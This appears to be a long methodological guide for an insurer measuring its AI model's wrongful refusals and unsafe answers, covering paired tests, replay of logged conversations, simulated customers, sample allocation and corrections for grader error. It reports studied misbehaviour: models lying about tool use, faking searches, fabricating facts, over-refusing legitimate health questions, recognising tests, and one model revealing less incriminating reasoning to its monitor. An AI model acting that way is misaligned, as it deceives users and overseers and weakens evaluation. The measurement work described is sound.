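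Fine-tuning, or training a model further on an organization's own examples, changes the model. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on its friendliest call-center transcripts could unintentionally make the model's advice less reliable, as happened when researchers tuned models to sound warm. The insurer should treat the published rates as rates for a different model until a comparison shows otherwise, and should not rely on standard benchmarks alone for that comparison.

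### A paired test

A deployer can check many of these differences in a day or two by sending the same few hundred prompts through the vendor's configuration and its own. The comparison works best when the deployer

- draws the prompts from its own logs or a pilot, by category, with personal details replaced;
- uses the same model version and reasoning settings as the vendor, with the vendor's system prompt or none, depending on which published rate it wants to check;
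- runs its own configuration complete, with its system prompt, documents, tools and filters;
- has one grader judge all the responses without knowing which configuration produced them.

Real requests are better than invented ones partly because models sometimes recognize tests. The deployer should do both runs on the same day, since a vendor can retune its filters without changing the model's name. The deployer should also run the vendor's configuration twice to see how many results change by chance, because models do not always give the same response to the same prompt.

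Only the prompts with different outcomes in the two configurations reveal a difference. Write *a* for the number that only the deployer's configuration refused, *b* for the number that only the vendor's refused, and *n* for the number of prompts. Then

difference in refusal rate = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

standard error = √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

If no outcomes differ, the standard error is zero, which is misleading. In that case, 3 / *n* gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the difference.

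The deployer should decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate, as Gringras did. Suppose an error of 500 refusals a month in any one category, or 0.5 points of the total, would not change the insurer's staffing plans. Dividing 0.5 by each category's share of the workload gives a margin of 0.61 points for administrative requests, 2.9 for health and 50 for distress. A 50-point margin may be acceptable for staffing, but it would be reckless toward people in distress, so the insurer sets that margin at 5 points. It then keeps a published rate if the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin, replaces the rate if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise tests more prompts.

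| Category | Prompts | Refused in both | Only in insurer's | Only in vendor's | Difference in points (95% interval) | Margin | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (at most 0.60) | 0.61 | Keep |
| Health | 100 | 2 | 18 | 0 | +18 (10 to 26) | 2.9 | Replace |
| Personal distress | 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 (−2 to 4) | 5 | Keep |

Pairing makes a small test more informative because both configurations are tested on the same easy and difficult prompts. The margin of error for distress is about 3.4 points, but it would have been about 6.3 with a separate set of 100 prompts for each configuration. Even so, the interval is rough when only three outcomes differ.

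The vendor's configuration also refused 0%, 2% and 5% of the insurer's prompts in the three categories, matching the published rates. This suggests that the insurer's prompts are not much harder than the vendor's and that the two graders apply similar standards, although 2 refusals in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. If the rates had differed, the insurer would have had to replace the published rates even in categories where the two configurations agreed.

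With the new health rate of 20%, the estimate becomes 3.45%. Because the health rate was measured on 100 prompts, the total could plausibly be between about 2,300 and 5,000 refusals a month. Testing more health prompts would narrow the range.

Someone should read all 21 pairs with different outcomes before the insurer acts on the result, because scoring mistakes can look like changes in behavior. Gringras found that a fault in the scoring software had created a false 48-point gap, and calculated that detecting refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

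To find the cause of the 18 new refusals, the insurer can start from the vendor's configuration and add its own system prompt, documents and filter one at a time. If the vendor's filter is responsible, the insurer may not be able to turn it off, but some APIs return a reason with a blocked request that shows whether the filter or the model refused.

The same procedure works for unsafe answers, with harmful prompts in place of legitimate ones. The test should include harmful requests that the insurer's documents could help to answer. A large increase in unsafe answers will show up in a few hundred prompts, but a small one may not, since such answers are often too rare to measure with so few prompts.

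## Replaying past conversations through the model you are considering

An organization that already runs an assistant, or has run a pilot, can take a random sample of its recorded conversations and have the new model write the next response in each. The sample contains every kind of request in roughly its usual proportion, so the organization doesn't have to sort prompts into categories, as it would for a paired test, or borrow published rates and calculate weights. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and published a large study of it in June 2026.

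### OpenAI's procedure

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed ChatGPT conversations through new models in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
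3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

Fixing the grader's instructions in advance prevents anyone from adjusting a definition after seeing the results, but it does not make the grader accurate. If the grader misses half of all unsafe answers before and after release, the forecast could exactly match the measured rate while both are half the true rate.

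The new model writes only one response per conversation. The earlier replies are still the old model's, and the user never reacts to the new response. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. An insurer worried about long conversations on self-harm should not rely on that finding, because a single replayed response cannot show how a conversation would have developed with the new model from the start.

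### Forecasts for three GPT-5 releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, which left three releases to forecast. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine kinds of misaligned behavior, such as inventing facts.

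Wrongful refusal was not among the 20 behaviors OpenAI tracked. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method could apply to any property of a deployed model, but the study does not show how accurate it would be for refusals. Refusals should be easier to forecast in one respect, because they are more frequent. The insurer sees hundreds or thousands of them per 100,000 requests, while most of those 20 behaviors occurred fewer than 100 times per 100,000 responses.

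The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

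Replaying past conversations predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The true rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the predicted rate.

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all 60 forecasts. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the production rates on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviors are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

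Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat the assumption of no change. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. The result for those 8 is less surprising than it looks, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. Nobody knows beforehand which behaviors will change that much. Still, large changes matter most to a deployer, who cannot predict them from the old rate.

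A firm that measures its current model's refusal rate should compare that rate with the replay forecast. If the two are close, replay has added little information. If they differ a lot, the firm should read the responses behind the difference before trusting either figure.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper's main results use the April forecasts.

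No other developer appears to have published a similar test on its own production traffic, so the evidence comes from one company's models and graders. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a planned six-week outside review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception.

### Comparison with hard-prompt tests

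For nine kinds of disallowed content, the study also compared replay with the kind of test OpenAI reports in its system cards, which uses real prompts that earlier models handled badly. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the other test in 7 (54%).

Three of the hard-prompt tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the tests recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, a gap that could easily be chance. Still, a test that no longer produces failures has a weakness that a deployer can spot on a system card.

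Results on hard prompts can also change in the opposite direction from results in production. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in production. This can happen when a model gets worse at the difficult cases in a test set but better at the more ordinary ones that make up most of the traffic.

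In the same data, GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the hard prompts about sexual content, about 60 times its production rate for that behavior. For violence it failed on 16.9%, about 1,200 times its production rate. These ratios differ so much that no standard factor could convert hard-prompt scores into production rates.

OpenAI has earlier models' test scores and production rates, so it can fit a separate conversion for each behavior. Replay was still more accurate than these converted scores for 6 of the 9 behaviors (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes. In the forecasts they registered before release, replay was more accurate for 7 of the 9 behaviors, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

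### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change after the release or because the replay environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use. Write *F* for the original forecast, *S* for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and *P* for its production rate. Then

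*F* / *P* = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *P*)

*F* and *S* use the same model and environment, so *F* / *S* shows the effect of the change in conversations. *S* and *P* use the same model and source of conversations, so *S* / *P* shows the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the replays had reproduced it perfectly, the worst error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replays with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, since the same web search may return something different months later.

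The change in conversations mattered less, probably because people used successive GPT-5 models in similar ways. More recent logs might reduce this error further, because rates also change during a deployment. The result would not apply to a product that is about to change. If the insurer's assistant can only answer questions today but will file claims next month, its logs contain no requests to file a claim.

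A deployer can check its replay environment before trying any new model by replaying the model it already uses. Suppose the insurer has launched with the filter that refuses 20% of legitimate health questions, and its logs show that the deployed system refuses 3.45% of all legitimate requests. If the insurer replays a sample through the same model and gets 0.39%, the replay is almost certainly bypassing the filter.

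The insurer should find the missing component and add it to the replays of the models that will use it, rather than multiply every replay result by 3.45 / 0.39, or about 8.8. If a model from another vendor had no such filter and refused 0.5% of requests in replay, multiplying would change an accurate forecast of 0.5% to 4.4%.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model is also less likely to recognize a test when it is given replayed conversations instead of invented prompts. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse with customers.

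Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replays as evaluations. For six groups of traditional tests, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

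A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's hidden reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found these in 0.12% of production conversations, 0.076% of replays and between 0.84% and 76% of the traditional tests.

Replays scored slightly lower than real traffic on both measures. One possible explanation, from a reply to the forum post announcing *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this may happen less in a replay that does not simulate tools.

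The six groups of traditional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and research questions. None was a set of ordinary harmful or sensitive prompts like those behind most published safety rates. OpenAI also says many of its traditional tests draw on production traffic and so don't have this problem. The finding is therefore a good reason to prefer real conversations to invented ones, but it provides little evidence on whether replay is better in this respect than a hard-prompt test built from real conversations.

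Outside researchers have found that it is hard to make invented conversations look real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario to test another. The researchers showed the tested model a Petri transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the Petri transcript 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 1% of the time, while a model that could not tell them apart would choose it 50% of the time. These figures rose to 26% and 6% when the tested model criticized each invented message, the inventing model rewrote it, and the tested model picked the most realistic version. In coding tests, running the model inside the same software as a real coding agent raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5's only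 from 0.1% to 3%.

Removing personal data could also make real conversations look artificial. A placeholder such as "[medication]" is fine for staff who are sorting requests, but in a replay it may look like a test to the model and hide the detail that would have caused a refusal. A realistic substitute, such as another drug of the same type, is probably better.

### Simulating tools

When an assistant can take actions, replaying its conversations could repeat those actions. If a member asked the insurer's assistant to cancel a policy, the replay must not cancel anything, but it must still give the model a believable reply from the cancellation system so that the model can continue.

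Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. Four aids made the simulated replies more realistic:

- the original session, so that a repeated tool call gets the same result as before, including any error;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside access;
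- a database of past tool calls and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

A detector based on GPT-5.4 then compared a session's real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the detector against each other over eight rounds, and both used GPT-5.4, so a different detector might still detect differences.

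Realistic tool replies matter only if they lead to accurate rates of misbehavior. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars. The paper also forecasts rates for agents based on GPT-5.5, but does not compare the forecasts with what the agents later did.

OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside customers use the agent differently. The grader looked for misbehavior in the model's written reasoning, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because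 the grader had less evidence to find.

The insurer's tools are simpler than a coding agent's, so it can often reuse the recorded replies. If the new model looks up the same claim as the old one, it gets the same record. If it makes a call the old model never made, the insurer needs a test copy of the system or a simulated reply. The insurer should track the share of such calls, because the forecast becomes less reliable as that share grows.

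### Public conversations as a stand-in

An organization without logs could replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in production. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

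A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports slightly different figures because it adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI's graders normally read the model's hidden reasoning when they look for misaligned behavior, but outsiders usually cannot see it. In the paper, the average error for these behaviors was 2.5 when the graders had access to the reasoning and 3.1 when they did not. In the post, the corresponding errors were 3.6 and 4.0.

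Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviors that arise when a model works as an agent, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 behaviors in this group and found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That number must come from a different calculation than the 3.6, since these six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviors that the 3.6 covers. Larger errors are plausible in any case, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and few would have involved tools.

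Even the average error of 2.44 is probably too optimistic for a business. It measures how well WildChat predicts ChatGPT's rates, and WildChat's users were chatting with earlier OpenAI models. Nobody has shown that WildChat predicts the rates of an insurer's assistant.

Public conversations may be more useful for comparing vendors, because anyone can send the same ones to every model. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). But neither ranking has been checked against the other companies' production traffic, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models.

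### What a customer firm can replay

A deployer's own logs are the best material for replay because a vendor's forecast would describe somebody else's users. OpenAI left out ChatGPT Enterprise and API traffic, where most business use would appear, so its results do not show how accurate replay would be for a business product. It also left out conversations with file attachments. An insurer whose members send photographs of bills should include those conversations in its own replays.

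To replay a conversation, the insurer has to record its text and, for each request, the model version, the system prompt, the documents the search returned, the tools' replies and any filter decisions. The check on the current model should use the system prompt and documents from the time of the conversation, while the replay of a new model should use the system prompt that the insurer plans to launch with.

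The insurer can manage without the hidden reasoning, since unsafe answers and refusals are visible in the response. Its lower traffic is a greater disadvantage. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and the insurer receives only 100,000 legitimate requests a month.

The old model also affects what is in the logs. If the current assistant keeps refusing questions about symptoms, some members will rephrase them, so the same question appears several times, and others will stop asking. A replay would then give a wrong estimate of how often members would ask a more willing model such questions. Changing vendors adds another uncertainty, because OpenAI's tests against production always used old and new models from the same company.

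Replaying ordinary chats is cheap. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party listing, gives September prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word.) If each of 10,000 requests used 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the replay would cost $800, or $400 at the half-price batch rate. Grading the responses could easily cost more.

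### Simulating the customers as well

Some firms also simulate the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its support agents this way. One model plays a customer with a goal and a style of speaking, and simulated tools replace the bank's systems. Unlike a recorded user, the simulated customer reacts to what the new agent says, so the test can cover a whole conversation.

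The researchers checked the method on four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, with 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version. A grader scored both sets for failures such as mishandling a request for a replacement card. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in between. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, which just prompted one model to play the customer and another to play the tools, ranked the best version last.

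The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, but only 22.4% of the simulated customers were that brief. A new model might refuse a terse message and answer a detailed one on the same subject, so an insurer should not estimate the model's refusal rate from simulated customers like these.

Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation to decide which versions deserve a live trial, and do not expect it to reproduce production figures. It seems to work well enough for choosing versions to test. In a live trial, an open-weight model they had chosen through simulation raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points. They did not measure unsafe answers or wrongful refusals, and two of the paper's 16 authors work for the company that makes the simulator.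 The insurer could use simulated members to explore long conversations about distress, where replay is weakest, and use replay to estimate how often each behavior occurs.

### Consent and data terms

OpenAI replayed only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying information automatically and published only aggregate results. An insurer's members have probably not given similar permission, so the insurer's lawyers need to confirm that its privacy notice and the law allow testing with recorded conversations.

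Sending old conversations to a new vendor also discloses health information to that vendor. In the United States, an insurer generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor can handle such data for it. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers one for eligible API services if the customer uses them with zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. The insurer should check that the agreement covers the service it will use for the replay, including the cheaper batch service, and sign one with every vendor it wants to compare.

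The insurer has to leave out members who object to this use. If that changes the share of health or distress requests, it can reweight the replayed results to match its full traffic.

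## Grading a local sample and combining it with published results

Whether the insurer uses replay, a pilot or the live product, it gets its own configuration's responses to its members' requests. Someone then has to decide which responses are wrongful refusals. Careful grading is slow, so suppose the insurer has time to grade 600 responses to legitimate requests.

### Dividing 600 grades among the categories

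Proportional allocation samples each category according to its share of the workload, which here means grading 492 administrative responses, 102 about health and 6 about distress. Most of the grading would therefore check whether the model answers administrative questions, such as those about claim forms.

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also considers how much the results vary within each category. Write *w* for a category's share of the workload, *s* for the standard deviation of its results and *N* for the total number of grades. The category then gets

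*n* = *N* × *ws* / (sum of *ws* over all categories)

For a yes-or-no result with rate *r*, *s* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is largest at 50% and shrinks toward zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on evaluating models with a limited labeling budget, explains that this division of the budget gives the weighted estimate the smallest variance possible for that budget.

The formula uses the rates that the insurer is trying to measure, so the insurer has to start with guesses. It guesses 0.5% for administrative requests, 5% for distress and 10% for health. The health guess lies between the vendor's 2% and the 20% from the paired test.

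| Category | *w* | Planning rate | *s* | *ws* | Neyman | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 0.82 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 0.0578 | 312 | 492 |
| Health | 0.17 | 10% | 0.300 | 0.0510 | 276 | 102 |
| Personal distress | 0.01 | 5% | 0.218 | 0.0022 | 12 | 6 |

If the guesses are right, proportional allocation would need about 970 grades to match the precision of these 600.

Bad guesses can make Neyman allocation worse than proportional allocation. If the insurer had planned with the vendor's rates of 0%, 2% and 5%, the formula would have assigned 0, 550 and 50 grades, leaving 82% of the workload unexamined. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The study used automatic scores to guess where human grades would vary, and tested the resulting allocations on 19 question-answering systems. Compared with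 proportional allocation, the squared error fell for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for the worst one. For that system, the automatic scorer gave near-certain scores to one group of answers, so the group got five labels instead of 25, although people judged that 23% of its answers lacked support from the cited evidence.

The gains can also be modest even when the guesses are good. On a general-knowledge benchmark in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), proportional allocation reduced squared error to 91% of its level under simple random sampling, and Neyman allocation based on a smaller model's uncertainty reduced it to about 84%. The insurer has more to gain because its categories probably differ more. It should still err on the high side when choosing a planning rate for administrative requests.

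Another option is to grade a small pilot first and use its results to set the allocation. Liu and colleagues found that this can reduce the error, but when they pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Neyman allocation also optimizes only for the overall rate. Twelve responses give very little information about members in distress, for whom the insurer set a tolerance of 5 points. Reserving 100 grades for distress and allocating the other 500 by the formula would widen the planned margin on the overall rate only from 0.89 to 0.95 points, which seems worthwhile. Neyman allocation may not suit a yes-or-no decision either. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that when a firm decides on a release as the labels come in, this allocation can assign too few labels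 to the prompts that limit how quickly the firm can decide.

### The insurer's estimate

Suppose the insurer keeps the original allocation and finds 1 refusal among the administrative responses, 55 among the health responses and 1 among the distress responses. That is 57 of 600, or 9.5%, but the sample contains far more health questions than the workload does. Weighting each category's rate by its share gives

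0.82 × 0.32% + 0.17 × 19.9% + 0.01 × 8.3% = 3.7%

The variance formula from the reweighting step gives a standard error of 0.49 percentage points and an approximate 95% interval of 2.8% to 4.7%, or 2,800 to 4,700 wrongly refused requests a month. The 3.45% from the paired test falls within this interval.

That interval relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that errors are symmetric around the estimate. This is reasonable for health, with 55 refusals and 221 answers. With a single refusal it breaks down, because one refusal more or less would double the rate or reduce it to zero, and the lower limit falls below zero. In simulations, *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) found that normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely in small samples, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian ones performed well. With *z* = 1.96 for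 95% confidence, the Wilson limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Category | Refusals | Rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 1 of 312 | 0.32% | −0.31% to 0.95% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| Health | 55 of 276 | 19.9% | 15.2% to 24.6% | 15.6% to 25.0% |
| Personal distress | 1 of 12 | 8.3% | −7.3% to 24.0% | 1.5% to 35.4% |

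To combine the categories, the insurer can take the distance from each rate to its upper Wilson limit, multiply it by the category's share, square the results, add them up and take the square root. This gives the distance from the overall rate to its upper limit, and the same calculation with the lower Wilson limits gives the distance to its lower limit. The interval for the overall rate becomes 3.0% to 5.2%. The upper limit is about 500 refusals a month higher than before, mainly because one refusal in 312 is consistent with a much higher administrative rate.

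Many analysts would use the bootstrap instead, which recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it for samples under 100, because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow. The distress sample shows why, because about 35% of resamples from its 1 refusal and 11 answers would contain no refusal.

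### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far the counts of 1, 55 and 1 have been taken at face value. If a grader with known error rates produced them, the insurer can apply the same Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, that it used for its distress classifier. Here *r* is the share of real refusals that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of other responses that it wrongly calls refusals. For a grader that catches 90% of refusals and correctly clears 99.9% of other responses, the corrected rate is

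(3.73% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 4.0%

The correction is small because *f* is tiny. A grader that cleared 99% of other responses would also look very good, but it would wrongly flag about 1% of all responses, more than twice the reweighted estimate of 0.39%. If the true rate were 0.39%, this grader would report 1.35%.

The error rates *r* and *f* are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a variance that allows for this. Adapted to a weighted estimate, it is

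variance = [*V* + (1 − *R*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *R*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

where *V* is the variance before correction, *R* is the corrected rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of refusals and other responses on which people checked the grader. If the insurer's staff had checked 100 refusals and 1,000 other responses, the interval would be 2.9% to 5.2%. For the insurer's numbers, the best use of a fixed checking budget is about two and a half other responses for each refusal. The paper suggests finding this ratio with a pilot of, for example, ten responses of each kind, but ten responses would almost never reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand.

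Estimating the rate directly from human labels is sometimes more precise than using the same number of labels to measure the errors of a machine that grades every response. The same paper gives a formula for when this is true. By that formula, the grader that clears 99% of other responses is worth using when the true rate is 4%, but not when it is 0.39%.

Language models recognize refusals well in ordinary cases but less well in borderline ones. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a model's labels for full, partial and no refusal matched a person's on 248 of 250 responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a refusal classifier agreed with the majority of three people on 89.5% of responses to deliberately confusing prompts, and the difficult responses tended to be partial answers on which the people also disagreed. A check in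 *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* focused on responses where errors were likely. A person agreed with 59 of the 66 automated "declined" labels, and seven of the eight disagreements overall were false alarms. Before grading starts, the insurer should therefore decide whether an answer that explains a drug but withholds the dose counts as a refusal.

A high agreement figure can also be misleading. A grader that never reported a refusal would agree with the insurer's staff on about 96% of responses but miss every refusal. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to grade the same responses in six languages. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, one grader's verdicts on refusal matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but its chance-corrected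 agreement was zero because almost every verdict was "no". The graders were also less consistent in judging the safety of such advice than the safety of responses to violent requests, which is a particular concern for a health insurer.

A grader's error rates can differ by language, category and model, so one correction may not fit all of them. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between a refusal grader and native speakers was 0.85 to 0.91 in four Indic languages but 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so someone who read them could have fixed most of the problem quickly.

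*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied graders of exam answers and found that applying a grader's error rates from one model's answers to another's can reverse a comparison. On biology questions, the difference *r* − *f* for one grader was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, errors in estimating it have large effects. An insurer comparing two assistants should measure the grader's error rates on each assistant's answers.

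Software can count some refusals without a grader. Weidener and colleagues report that most refusals by Anthropic's models in one of their tests came back as notices from the API's filter. Where graders are used, someone should look at the raw grades. One of the graders in their study marked 58.1% of responses as empty or unresponsive, while two others marked 17.3% and 10.5%. The responses contained long technical answers, and the first grader had failed.

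### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small human-graded sample to correct the average of many machine grades. It is the correction that Zhang and colleagues use for cheap signals, with their multiplier *b* fixed at 1. In the form given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*,

estimate = *M* − (*M*′ − *H*)

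*M* is the machine-graded refusal rate on the large set, *M*′ is the machine-graded rate on the small sample, and *H* is the human-graded rate on that sample.

Suppose the insurer's staff graded the 276 health responses themselves and found the 55 refusals. A model grades the same 276 and reports 52, made up of 50 real refusals and 2 false alarms. It then grades another 5,000 health responses and reports 1,050 refusals, or 21.0%. The estimate for health is

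21.0% − (52 − 55) / 276 = 22.1%

The margin of error falls from 4.7 points to 2.2, the same margin the staff would get by grading nearly 1,400 responses. Using 22.1% instead of 19.9% makes the insurer's overall rate 4.1%.

Arawjo gives a formula for predicting this gain:

effective number of human grades = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human grades, *N* is the number of responses the machine graded, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of grades. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades and a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, and considers a machine grader not worth using if *ρ*² is below about 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that a grader explaining half the variation in human grades roughly halves the number of human grades needed.

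The same grader can pass that test in one category and fail it in another. Suppose a grader catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other responses. At a refusal rate of 20%, as in health, *ρ*² is about 0.83. At 0.3%, as in administrative requests, it is about 0.19, because most of the responses the grader flagged would be false alarms. PPI would therefore help the insurer least in the category that makes up most of its workload.

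Rare refusals also make the interval unreliable. If the staff and the machine agreed on all 312 administrative responses, the correction and its estimated error would both be zero, although the machine could still be wrong on nearly 1% of responses. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine predictions to help choose which items to label, reports that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

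The staff could instead read every response the machine grader flags. In 10,000 administrative responses with a true refusal rate of 0.3%, the grader would flag about 127, and reading them would remove the 100 or so false alarms. The grader would also miss about three real refusals, and a random check of several hundred unflagged responses would probably find none of them. The insurer could assume that the grader misses the same share of refusals in administrative responses as in health responses, as long as the insurer reports that assumption.

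Stratified PPI applies the correction within each category and then adds the results, weighted by their shares:

estimate = sum of *w* × (*M* − (*M*′ − *H*))

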